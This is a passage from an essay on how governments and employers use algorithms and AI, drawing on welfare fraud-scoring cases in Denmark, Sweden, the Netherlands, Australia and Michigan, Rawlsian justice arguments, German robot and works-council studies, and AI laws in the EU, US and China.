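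### Investigations in Denmark and Sweden

In a November 2024 report, Amnesty International found that the Danish benefits agency, Udbetaling Danmark, used up to 60 models to identify possible fraud. One flagged pensioners and parents who claimed benefits as single people but might be living with a partner. Unusual living arrangements could count against a claimant. Another model used people's ties to countries outside Europe, which Amnesty considered discriminatory.

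The agency said that caseworkers, not models, made the decisions, and it rejected Amnesty's description of its work as a form of social scoring. But it refused to give Amnesty full access to the code and data, so outsiders couldn't find out how often the models wrongly flagged people or who those people were. Without an independent audit, it is hard to say how much harm the models do.

In 2013, the Swedish Social Insurance Agency began using machine learning to check claims for the benefit that parents receive when they stay at home with a sick child. In 2017 it also investigated about 1,000 claims chosen at random. This makes the evidence from Sweden better, because researchers can compare how common errors are in each group with how often the system flags that group.

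Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet obtained those figures and published their analysis in November 2024. They found that the system was more likely to flag women, people with foreign backgrounds, people on low incomes and people without a degree, and more likely to flag them wrongly. Claimants with the highest scores went to fraud investigators, who could delay payment and ask other people about them. The agency maintained that the system was lawful but reportedly stopped using it in 2025, while Sweden's privacy regulator was examining the case.

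Swedish officials could have run the same comparison years earlier with their existing data. A government inspectorate had warned in 2018 that the system did not treat people equally. Any agency can check a few hundred random cases each year, and if it doesn't, it has no good way of knowing which people its system treats unfairly.

### Gabriel's argument from the basic structure

Rawls's principles apply to the *basic structure* of society, meaning its main institutions and how they fit together to shape people's lives. He said very little about technology. *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* (Gabriel, 2022) argues that AI systems are now part of that structure when governments and firms use them to decide matters such as welfare, bail, housing or loans.

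He gives two reasons, both taken from Rawls. The first is that these systems profoundly affect people's prospects. The second is that they affect what Rawls called background justice. Even fair transactions can add up, over time, to inequalities that leave some people unable to refuse whatever the powerful offer them. Taxes, benefits and similar institutions are supposed to prevent this, and an algorithm that decides who receives benefits affects whether those institutions succeed.

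A government must therefore be able to justify the system publicly, in terms that people with different beliefs could accept, so making the agency more efficient is not reason enough. It must test the system before using it and explain in ordinary language how well it works. The system must also respect basic liberties, so it cannot apply a rule more strictly to people of one nationality. These liberties may include a right to privacy.

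Gabriel's last requirement concerns the worst off and has a weaker and a stronger form. Under the weaker form, a system is unjust if it leaves the most disadvantaged worse off in absolute terms, whatever its other benefits. Under the stronger form, it must do as much for them as any alternative design could. He adds that a government can't meet this standard by letting a system do harm and paying people afterwards, because money doesn't restore a person's standing. Robodebt supports his point. The government refunded the money, but many victims told the court about the shame of being treated as cheats.

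We can apply this to the imaginary system with 100,000 claimants. Suppose that each of the 1,600 fraudsters it catches would have cost the government $5,000. The $8 million saved could pay the honest claimants about $82 more each. Suppose also that an innocent person who is flagged loses three months' benefit, or $3,000, and never gets it back. An honest claimant who doesn't know whether the system will flag her has a 5 per cent chance of losing that money. Her average loss is $150 and her gain is $82, so she should refuse the system even if she doesn't mind risk. But if the office keeps paying people while it investigates, a false flag causes her only some worry and paperwork, and she might well accept. Whether the model can be justified to the worst off can therefore depend on what the office does with its scores.

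The stronger form is more doubtful when applied to one system at a time. Suppose a housing office can give two people 2 units each, or give 2 to Ann and 6 to Ben. A health office can also give them 2 each, or 6 to Ann and 2 to Ben. Judged separately, neither unequal option helps the person who gets 2, so the difference principle rules both out. But if both offices choose the unequal option, Ann and Ben each get 8 in total instead of 4. Rawls meant the principle for the basic structure of society as a whole, and an agency that applies it to every program separately could leave the poorest with less. The weaker form seems a better test for a single system, and Robodebt would have failed it.

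### Appeals and reasons

Two signs that a society treats people as ends are that they can contest decisions and that they get real reasons for them. Gabriel's demand for public justification is close to both. Formal rights of appeal existed in Australia and the Netherlands but failed for years.

In many appeals against Robodebts, Australia's administrative tribunal rejected income averaging as a basis for the debt. The department cancelled those debts but kept sending the same kind of demand to other people. These decisions were not normally published, so later claimants had no way to know that others had won with the same argument. In its 2021 judgment, the court noted how unequal the contest was between the government and people who often could not understand the debt, let alone challenge it.

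Dutch parents could go to court too, but the courts upheld the all-or-nothing rule against them. The head of the privacy regulator later said these rulings were of "an unprecedented seriousness", according to DutchNews.nl's *Highest Dutch court accused of ‘discrimination’ after childcare benefits scandal* (2021). The officials who reviewed high-scoring applications did not know why the model had selected them, so they could not have explained the selection to parents. Some parents who asked for their files received pages mostly blacked out.

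Togo's programme did much less harm, but it didn't explain its decisions well either. A woman the model rejected could hardly learn why, because her score depended on a complicated combination of details about her phone use. If the government had published the formula, people might have changed their phone use in order to qualify. One remedy would be to let village committees or local officials add people the model had missed, which would also give people it rejected somebody to talk to.

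Agencies that look for fraud make a similar argument for secrecy, and they are partly right, because a published list of warning signs would help cheats avoid them. But an agency can tell a claimant which facts led to her investigation without publishing the whole model, and it can show the model to independent auditors. Explaining a bad system's decisions does not make them better, however. Amsterdam's officials could explain every score, and the scores were still no better than a caseworker's judgment.

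The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, several of which address these failures. It called for a clear route to review for anyone affected by an automated decision, a plain-language explanation of the process, and a way for independent experts to access the rules and algorithms. It also recommended publishing important tribunal decisions and giving a body the power to audit automated systems. For someone with no savings, the most useful proposal may be that officials should generally not collect a debt while she is disputing it.

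## Whether societies that protect people better use AI differently

Most Danish employees work under a collective agreement and can get fairly generous benefits if they lose their jobs, while most American employees have neither. If treating people as ends affects how a society uses AI, we should see the effect by comparing countries like these, but only if we decide beforehand what would count as evidence against the idea.

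Several protections that predate AI can serve as proxies for whether a society treats people as ends. We can measure the right to contest decisions by checking whether people get a hearing before their benefits stop. The share of workers covered by collective agreements measures worker representation, and it is about eight in ten in Denmark and about one in nine in the United States. The income floor is what a household without work has to live on. Surveys also measure trust in government, but its effect on AI use could go either way. People may trust a state because it treats them well, and they may then let it collect data that more suspicious citizens would refuse to hand over.

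Among people who expect protection to matter, some think it makes machines harder to introduce, while others think it leads employers to use them differently.

| View | How much AI firms adopt | What they use it for | What happens to displaced workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection slows AI | Less | Much the same things, but later | Fewer lose their jobs, but fewer new jobs appear |
| Protection redirects AI | About as much | More help for staff, less replacement and monitoring | More of them keep their jobs or retrain |
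| Protection makes no difference | Depends on wages, skills and industries | The same things as similar firms elsewhere | The same as in similar industries elsewhere |

The last column needs some care, because a country with generous benefits will have better-off unemployed people even if its firms use AI the same way firms elsewhere do. That is a good reason to have the benefits, but it doesn't show that they changed how anyone used AI.

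### Robots in the United States and Germany

Industrial robots have been in use long enough for economists to follow their effects over decades. *Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) studied American local labour markets, and *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) applied nearly the same method to Germany, where workers have stronger representation.

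Nobody had counted the robots in each town, so both studies estimated them from the local mix of industries. If a fifth of a county's workers make cars, and carmakers nationwide add 100 robots per thousand workers, the method assigns the county 20 new robots per thousand workers. The studies then compared places with high and low estimates. A slump in one industry might lead its firms to buy robots and cut jobs at the same time, which would make robots seem to eliminate more jobs than they do. To reduce that problem, both studies relied on how quickly the same industries had adopted robots in other countries.

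| | United States, 1990–2007 | Germany, 1994–2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Places compared | 722 commuting zones | 402 counties |
| Local jobs per extra robot | About 6 fewer | No clear change (estimate: 0.3 more) |
| Manufacturing | Largest losses | 1.7 fewer jobs per robot |
| Services | Losses in retail and personal services | 2.0 more jobs per robot |
| Average local wages | 0.77% lower with about one more robot per thousand workers | No clear change |
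| Who adjusted most | Blue-collar workers in routine jobs | Young people starting work |

The American figure of six jobs lost per robot, which MIT Sloan also reports, covers only the area where the robot is installed. Other areas gain from cheaper goods. After allowing for that, Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated a national loss of 3.3 jobs per robot, and wages 0.42 per cent lower for each extra robot per thousand workers.

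The German estimates are imprecise, especially for services. By the wider of Dauth and colleagues' margins of error, the effect of one robot on a German county might have been anything from a loss of about four jobs to a gain of nearly five. A loss of six is outside that range, so the difference between the countries is probably real.

In Germany, most of the burden from robots fell on people who had not yet started work. Robots made existing factory workers more likely to stay at the same plant, and about three-quarters of that effect came from workers changing occupation within the plant, often to a better-paid one. Those who had to leave their plant lost a good deal of income. Young people found fewer openings in manufacturing and more in services, and more of them went to university instead of taking an apprenticeship. Some of these young people may well have ended up better off.

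The results are worse for people near the bottom. Robots reduced the number of people out of work in 1994 who later moved into manufacturing, with no clear gain in services to make up for it. A country can therefore protect its factory workers well and still leave people without jobs in a weaker position.

Dauth and colleagues divided German regions by their union membership in 1993. In the more unionised regions, robots increased the number of workers who stayed at their plants by twice as much as in the less unionised ones, and manufacturing employment fell by about a third as much. This fits the idea that protecting workers changes how employers use automation. But the estimates are imprecise enough that the difference in job losses could be due to chance, and strongly unionised regions may differ in other ways too.

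Differences in industry could explain part of the contrast between the countries. Germany's new service jobs came mainly from robots in carmaking, and German carmakers export a great deal. A firm that can sell more cars abroad when its costs fall will need more cleaners, security guards and software contractors. An American town whose factory had no such market might lose factory jobs without gaining service jobs, even if its workers had the same rights as Germans.

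### Works councils and better robots

Factories within Germany can also be compared, because only some have a *works council*, a body that workers elect to represent them. Workers can set one up in any workplace with at least five permanent employees, but they have to take the initiative. A council can block a dismissal unless a labour court overrules it, and it shares decisions about working hours and monitoring. In 2015, 41 per cent of German workers had a council at their workplace. The share ranged from 9 per cent in the smallest eligible firms to 89 per cent in those with more than 500 employees.

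In *Organized Labor Versus Robots*, Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker (2025) followed production workers at plants that installed their first robots between 2015 and 2018. They matched each worker with a similar one in the same industry and occupation at a plant without robots. They did this separately for plants with and without works councils, then compared the results.

When robots arrived, workers at plants with a council were about 4 percentage points more likely to keep their jobs than workers at plants without one. Younger workers who left found new jobs fairly easily, with or without a council, but workers aged 55 and over did not. At plants without councils, these older workers' chance of having any job fell by around 3 percentage points within three years. Councils also seem to have prevented pay cuts for workers in routine manual jobs, whose wages ended up about 3.5 per cent higher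 than they would otherwise have been.

Works councils increased job security only where employers could easily replace workers. Where workers were scarce, plants without councils kept their staff too. So representation matters most when workers have the least bargaining power of their own, which is a reason for anyone concerned about the least fortunate to support it.

Plants with councils used as many robots per worker as other plants, but a larger share of their robots were big, highly productive machines that have to be fenced off. They also trained more of their staff. The training gap widened from about 5 percentage points to about 15 while the plants were introducing robots, then narrowed again. Findeisen and colleagues suggest that if a firm can't easily dismiss people, a robot that is only slightly cheaper than a worker isn't worth buying, and it makes more sense to buy one that raises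 output a lot and train the workers to do something else.

This is probably the best evidence that protection can redirect automation without stopping it. It isn't conclusive, because workers chose whether to set up councils, and plants with councils may already have had better managers or a longer-term outlook. The job-security result held up in checks for plant size and other investments, but the findings about robot quality and training come from simpler comparisons between plants.

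The pattern extends beyond Germany. *Advanced Technologies and Worker Voice* (Belloc, Burdin and Landini, 2023) looked at more than 20,000 European workplaces and found that those with employee representation made more use of advanced technology. But it observed each workplace only once, so it can't show whether the representation or the technology came first.

Protecting current workers may still harm other people. The economist Huetsch argues that unions make layoffs expensive, so firms hire fewer people instead, which shifts the harm from older workers to younger ones. He adds that firms may start shrinking before the machines arrive. This matches what happened to young Germans. Works councils answer to the employees who elect them, and unemployed young people can't vote in those elections.

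### The same question about AI

There is much less evidence on AI itself. *Worker voice and AI adoption*, an Oxford Internet Institute project on German works councils, describes worker voice as a possible way to make AI better for workers, but one that "remains largely unstudied".

*The Growing Use of AI in the Workplace* (Krzywdzinski and Wotschack, 2026) reports a 2025 survey of managers at 440 German companies and of 233 works council members. Among companies that used AI and had become more productive, 82 per cent put the time saved into better products and fewer errors, 70 per cent reduced overtime, and 40 per cent cut staff. The managers reported these outcomes themselves, and they may be more willing to talk about quality than about layoffs. Every company in the survey had a works council, so the figures can't show whether companies without one behave worse.

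Having a council doesn't guarantee much influence. Only 53 per cent of councils took part when their company introduced new technology, and 35 per cent had a say while it was still planning. Among the 160 companies that Krzywdzinski and Wotschack surveyed in both years, the number with a special agreement on AI rose from 2 to 12.

Some of the conflict is over what counts as AI. Since 2021, German works councils have been able to bring in an outside AI expert at the company's expense, which gives management a reason to avoid calling a program AI. *AI-Augmented Human Resource Management* (2026), a study based on interviews in German companies, reports that software vendors may also play down the AI in their products to avoid scrutiny.

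Councils also have little control over tools the employer never introduced. More than half of German employees use AI at work, mostly informally, according to ZEW's *Employees Use AI*. A translator who pastes documents into a free chatbot may be speeding up her own replacement, but her employer bought nothing for the council to question. Formal rules are spreading slowly. *Künstliche Intelligenz in deutschen Betrieben* (Friedrich and Kagerl, 2026) found that a quarter of German workplaces used generative AI, and that about half of those offered or planned training.

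Some evidence suggests that having a say at work makes employees more willing to use AI. *From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke, 2026) analysed a 2024 survey of about 36,600 workers in 35 European countries. In occupations where AI could do a lot, employees with more influence over decisions at work were more likely to use it than those in the same occupation with less. The difference remained after accounting for education and job content. Perhaps people experiment more when they don't expect the results to be used against them, though employers may also be more likely to consult employees who like new tools.

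### Use of AI, and attitudes to it

The Nordic countries are well ahead of most of Europe in using AI, which suggests that protecting people does not mainly slow its adoption. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, found that 42 per cent of Danish firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, along with 38 per cent in Finland and 35 per cent in Sweden, compared with an EU average of 20 per cent. In Norway, 56 per cent of people had used generative AI in the previous three months, compared with 33 per cent across the EU.

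How the United States compares with other countries depends on how AI use is measured. In *Mind the Gap*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) asked workers in seven countries the same question early in 2026. They found that 43 per cent of American workers used generative AI for their jobs, compared with 32 per cent in the six European countries, ranging from 26 per cent in Italy to 36 per cent in Britain. But Microsoft estimates use among all people of working age, largely from data on its own products. Its figures for the second half of 2025 were 46 per cent in Norway, 31 per cent in South Korea and 28 per cent in the United States.

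The figures for firms are just as hard to compare. American officials had been asking only whether firms used AI to produce goods and services. Brookings' *Mind the gap* (2026), a summary of research by Bick and colleagues, notes that five times as many European firms used AI for any purpose as used it for that one. The newer American figure, that a quarter of businesses use AI, includes very small firms that Eurostat leaves out. These numbers don't support the idea that strong protection keeps firms from using AI, though they aren't enough to show that Danish firms are ahead of American ones.

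Countries with weak social protection can also automate heavily, as South Korea does. Its income floor is low for such a rich country, and about 40 per cent of its old people are poor by the usual international measure. Yet it has more industrial robots per worker than any other country.

Attitudes to AI don't follow social protection in any simple way. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, half of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, which tied with Italy for the highest share. Sweden, the only Nordic country included, had a lower share, which fits the common claim that Nordic workers are relaxed about machines because they know they will be looked after. But Italians were as concerned as Americans despite having far stronger job protection, and South Korea had the lowest share, at 16 per cent. Koreans may associate electronics with the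 growth that made their country rich, or they may have had fewer bad experiences with the technology.

### What the laws promise

Differences in law are easier to see. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act of 2024 has banned *social scoring*, which means rating people over time by their behaviour or personal traits and then treating them badly in an unrelated setting, or more harshly than their behaviour deserves. The ban covers only some fraud scores. The European Commission's guidelines include a banned example in which a welfare agency estimates fraud from details such as the nationality of a claimant's spouse or what people do on social media. An agency that used only incomes and past claims would probably be allowed to continue.

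The Act allows systems that help decide who gets benefits, or whom to hire, promote or dismiss, but classes them as high-risk. Developers must test these systems, and a person must oversee them. People can ask for an explanation of decisions that seriously affect them, and employers must tell workers and their representatives before using such a system. These rules come close to the tests of whether people can contest decisions and get the real reasons for them.

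Most of this has been slow to take effect. The high-risk rules were due in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, to as late as December 2027 for these uses. The European Parliament and national governments backed a delay. The original Act also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make older systems comply. Many countries missed the deadline for naming the bodies responsible for enforcing the Act.

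Older European law has already stopped at least one system. In 2020 a court in The Hague ruled against SyRI, a Dutch program that combined data from many government offices to find possible benefit fraud. The program had been aimed at poor neighbourhoods. The court relied on the right to private life in the 1950 European Convention on Human Rights.

The United States has no general federal law on AI, but the Supreme Court held in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) that the Constitution requires states to offer welfare recipients a hearing before ending their payments. Since 2025, White House rules have also required federal agencies to test AI that affects access to benefits and to offer a way to appeal, although agencies can waive these requirements. The rules don't bind the states, which run unemployment insurance and much of the rest of the welfare system.

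Some states and cities have gone further. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI in ways that discriminate and required them to tell workers when they use it. Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 and then postponed it. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy, so it is uncertain how long some of these laws will last.

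New York City shows how little a law can do without enforcement. Since 2023, it has required employers to have hiring software checked for bias and to publish the results. City officials reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the state comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. Job applicants can't easily complain about the software if they don't know it was used.

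China's 2021 privacy law lets people demand an explanation of automated decisions that greatly affect them and refuse decisions made by a computer alone. Since March 2022, companies that assign work by algorithm have had to protect workers' pay and rest. That rule followed a magazine investigation of delivery riders who ran red lights to meet an app's deadlines. Officials told platforms not to base deadlines on the fastest times riders could achieve, and Meituan, the largest delivery company, promised to phase out fines for late deliveries by the end of 2025.

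Displaced workers in China have some protection too. In December 2025, Beijing's labour authorities publicised a case in which arbitrators ruled that a company had acted unlawfully when it dismissed a map-data worker because it had switched to AI. They reasoned that adopting AI was the company's own choice, so it couldn't treat the change as an unforeseeable event and make him bear the consequences. Few American employees could bring such a claim, because most employers in the United States can dismiss people for almost any reason.

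But Chinese workers depend on officials to take up their cause. All unions must belong to a federation under the Communist Party, and in 2021 police detained Chen Guojiang, who had organised riders through online groups. A rider may therefore get a fairer deadline without having any say in it. Gandhi drew roughly this distinction between helping the poorest person and giving him back control of his life. A citizen would also have little hope of using the privacy law against the security services.

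### Why generous states watch claimants closely

The Netherlands, Denmark and Sweden have some of the world's most generous welfare states, yet benefits offices in all three used software that singled out people with foreign backgrounds or unusual households. This is the strongest evidence against the view that societies that protect people better also use AI better. It suggests that a good income floor does not show that a society treats people as ends in themselves.

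Part of the explanation is money. Suppose one country pays a million people $3,000 a year each, another pays five million people $8,000 each, and 2 per cent of recipients in both are cheating. Fraud costs the first country $60 million a year and the second $800 million. A screening system that costs $50 million a year and stops half the fraud would lose money in the first country but save the second a net $350 million. Officials in the more generous country could therefore want such a system without being any more suspicious of recipients.

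Societies that protect people better also have better data. Nordic governments give every resident an identification number and keep linked records of addresses, incomes and families. These records let an agency pay a benefit without making anyone fill in a form, but they also let it look for pensioners who claim to live alone but may be living with someone. Voters pay high taxes for the welfare system, so politicians worry that stories about benefit cheats will turn voters against it.

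The conditions attached to a benefit also matter. If every parent gets the same child allowance, the agency only needs to know that the child exists and who looks after them. If single parents get more, the agency has a reason to ask whether a parent lives with a partner. So a country could reduce surveillance without lowering its income floor by attaching fewer conditions to benefits, although paying everyone would cost more.

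Less generous countries do the same thing. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used software to accuse about 40,000 people of fraud. When the state reviewed some 22,000 cases that the software had decided without human involvement, it found that 93 per cent of the accusations were wrong. The agency demanded the money back with penalties of up to four times the amount. Many people had a right to a hearing but didn't know there was anything to contest, because the agency had sent the accusation to an online account they no longer used.

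The number of exposed failures may reflect a country's press and courts more than how badly it treats claimants. Journalists could show that the Swedish system was unfair because they obtained its results, and a Dutch court could stop SyRI because judges there can overrule the government. A country where nobody can get such records will appear to have no unfair algorithms.

If researchers combined generous benefits and respectful treatment into a single score for protection, they would rank Denmark near the top and miss why some Danes object to how their benefits agency treats them.

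### Wealth, industry and reverse causation

Where protective countries do use AI differently, the reason could be something other than protection, such as wealth. In Henseke's European data, output per worker had almost no correlation with how readily people in exposed jobs took up AI, once he adjusted for how many workers used computers most of the time. But computer use is partly a result of wealth, so adjusting for it may hide some of wealth's influence. Worldwide, wealth and AI use are clearly connected, since very few people in the poorest countries use AI at all.

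He also found that workplace training clearly predicted differences between countries, but employee influence, which predicted who used AI within occupations, did not. That fits poorly with the simplest version of the theory, in which countries that give workers more say adopt AI differently as a result. Thirty-five countries are too few to settle the question, and the Nordic ones are so similar that they hardly count as separate cases.

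The mix of jobs and firms accounts for much of the difference in AI use between countries. A country with many programmers and large companies will use more AI than one with many farms and small shops, whatever rights its workers have. Bick and colleagues attribute 55 per cent of the gap in workers' use of AI between the United States and Europe to such differences. When they added whether employers encouraged staff to use AI, they could account for nearly all of the gap. But employers can encourage AI use without protecting workers, as when an American firm trains all its staff to use a chatbot and dismisses a third of them the next year.

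State capacity is harder to separate from protection, because a government needs competent officials to run either a good appeals system or a large database. The same honest administration that looks after Norway's oil fund makes it easy to put public services online. If Norwegians are treated well by automated systems, competence might explain it just as well as respect does.

Automation may also affect how well a society protects people. In western Europe, regions with more robots have lost union members, mainly because jobs moved from unionised industries to others. A researcher who compared regions today might find weak unions where there are many robots and conclude that weak unions had led firms to adopt them. Automation can also strengthen protection, since a country that has grown rich through it can afford better benefits, and a firm whose machines are very profitable can afford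 to share decisions with its staff. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute much of Europe's faster adoption of robots to its ageing populations, and an older electorate may also vote for stronger job protection, so ageing could explain part of the link between the two.

Comparisons within one country avoid several of these problems, so the German studies deserve more weight than any ranking of nations. An even better test might use the thresholds in German law. Once a firm has 200 employees, for example, it must release one member of its works council from ordinary work to represent staff full time. Researchers could compare how firms with 190 and 210 employees use AI, since they should be alike in most other ways. They would have to check that firms weren't staying below 200 to avoid the rule.
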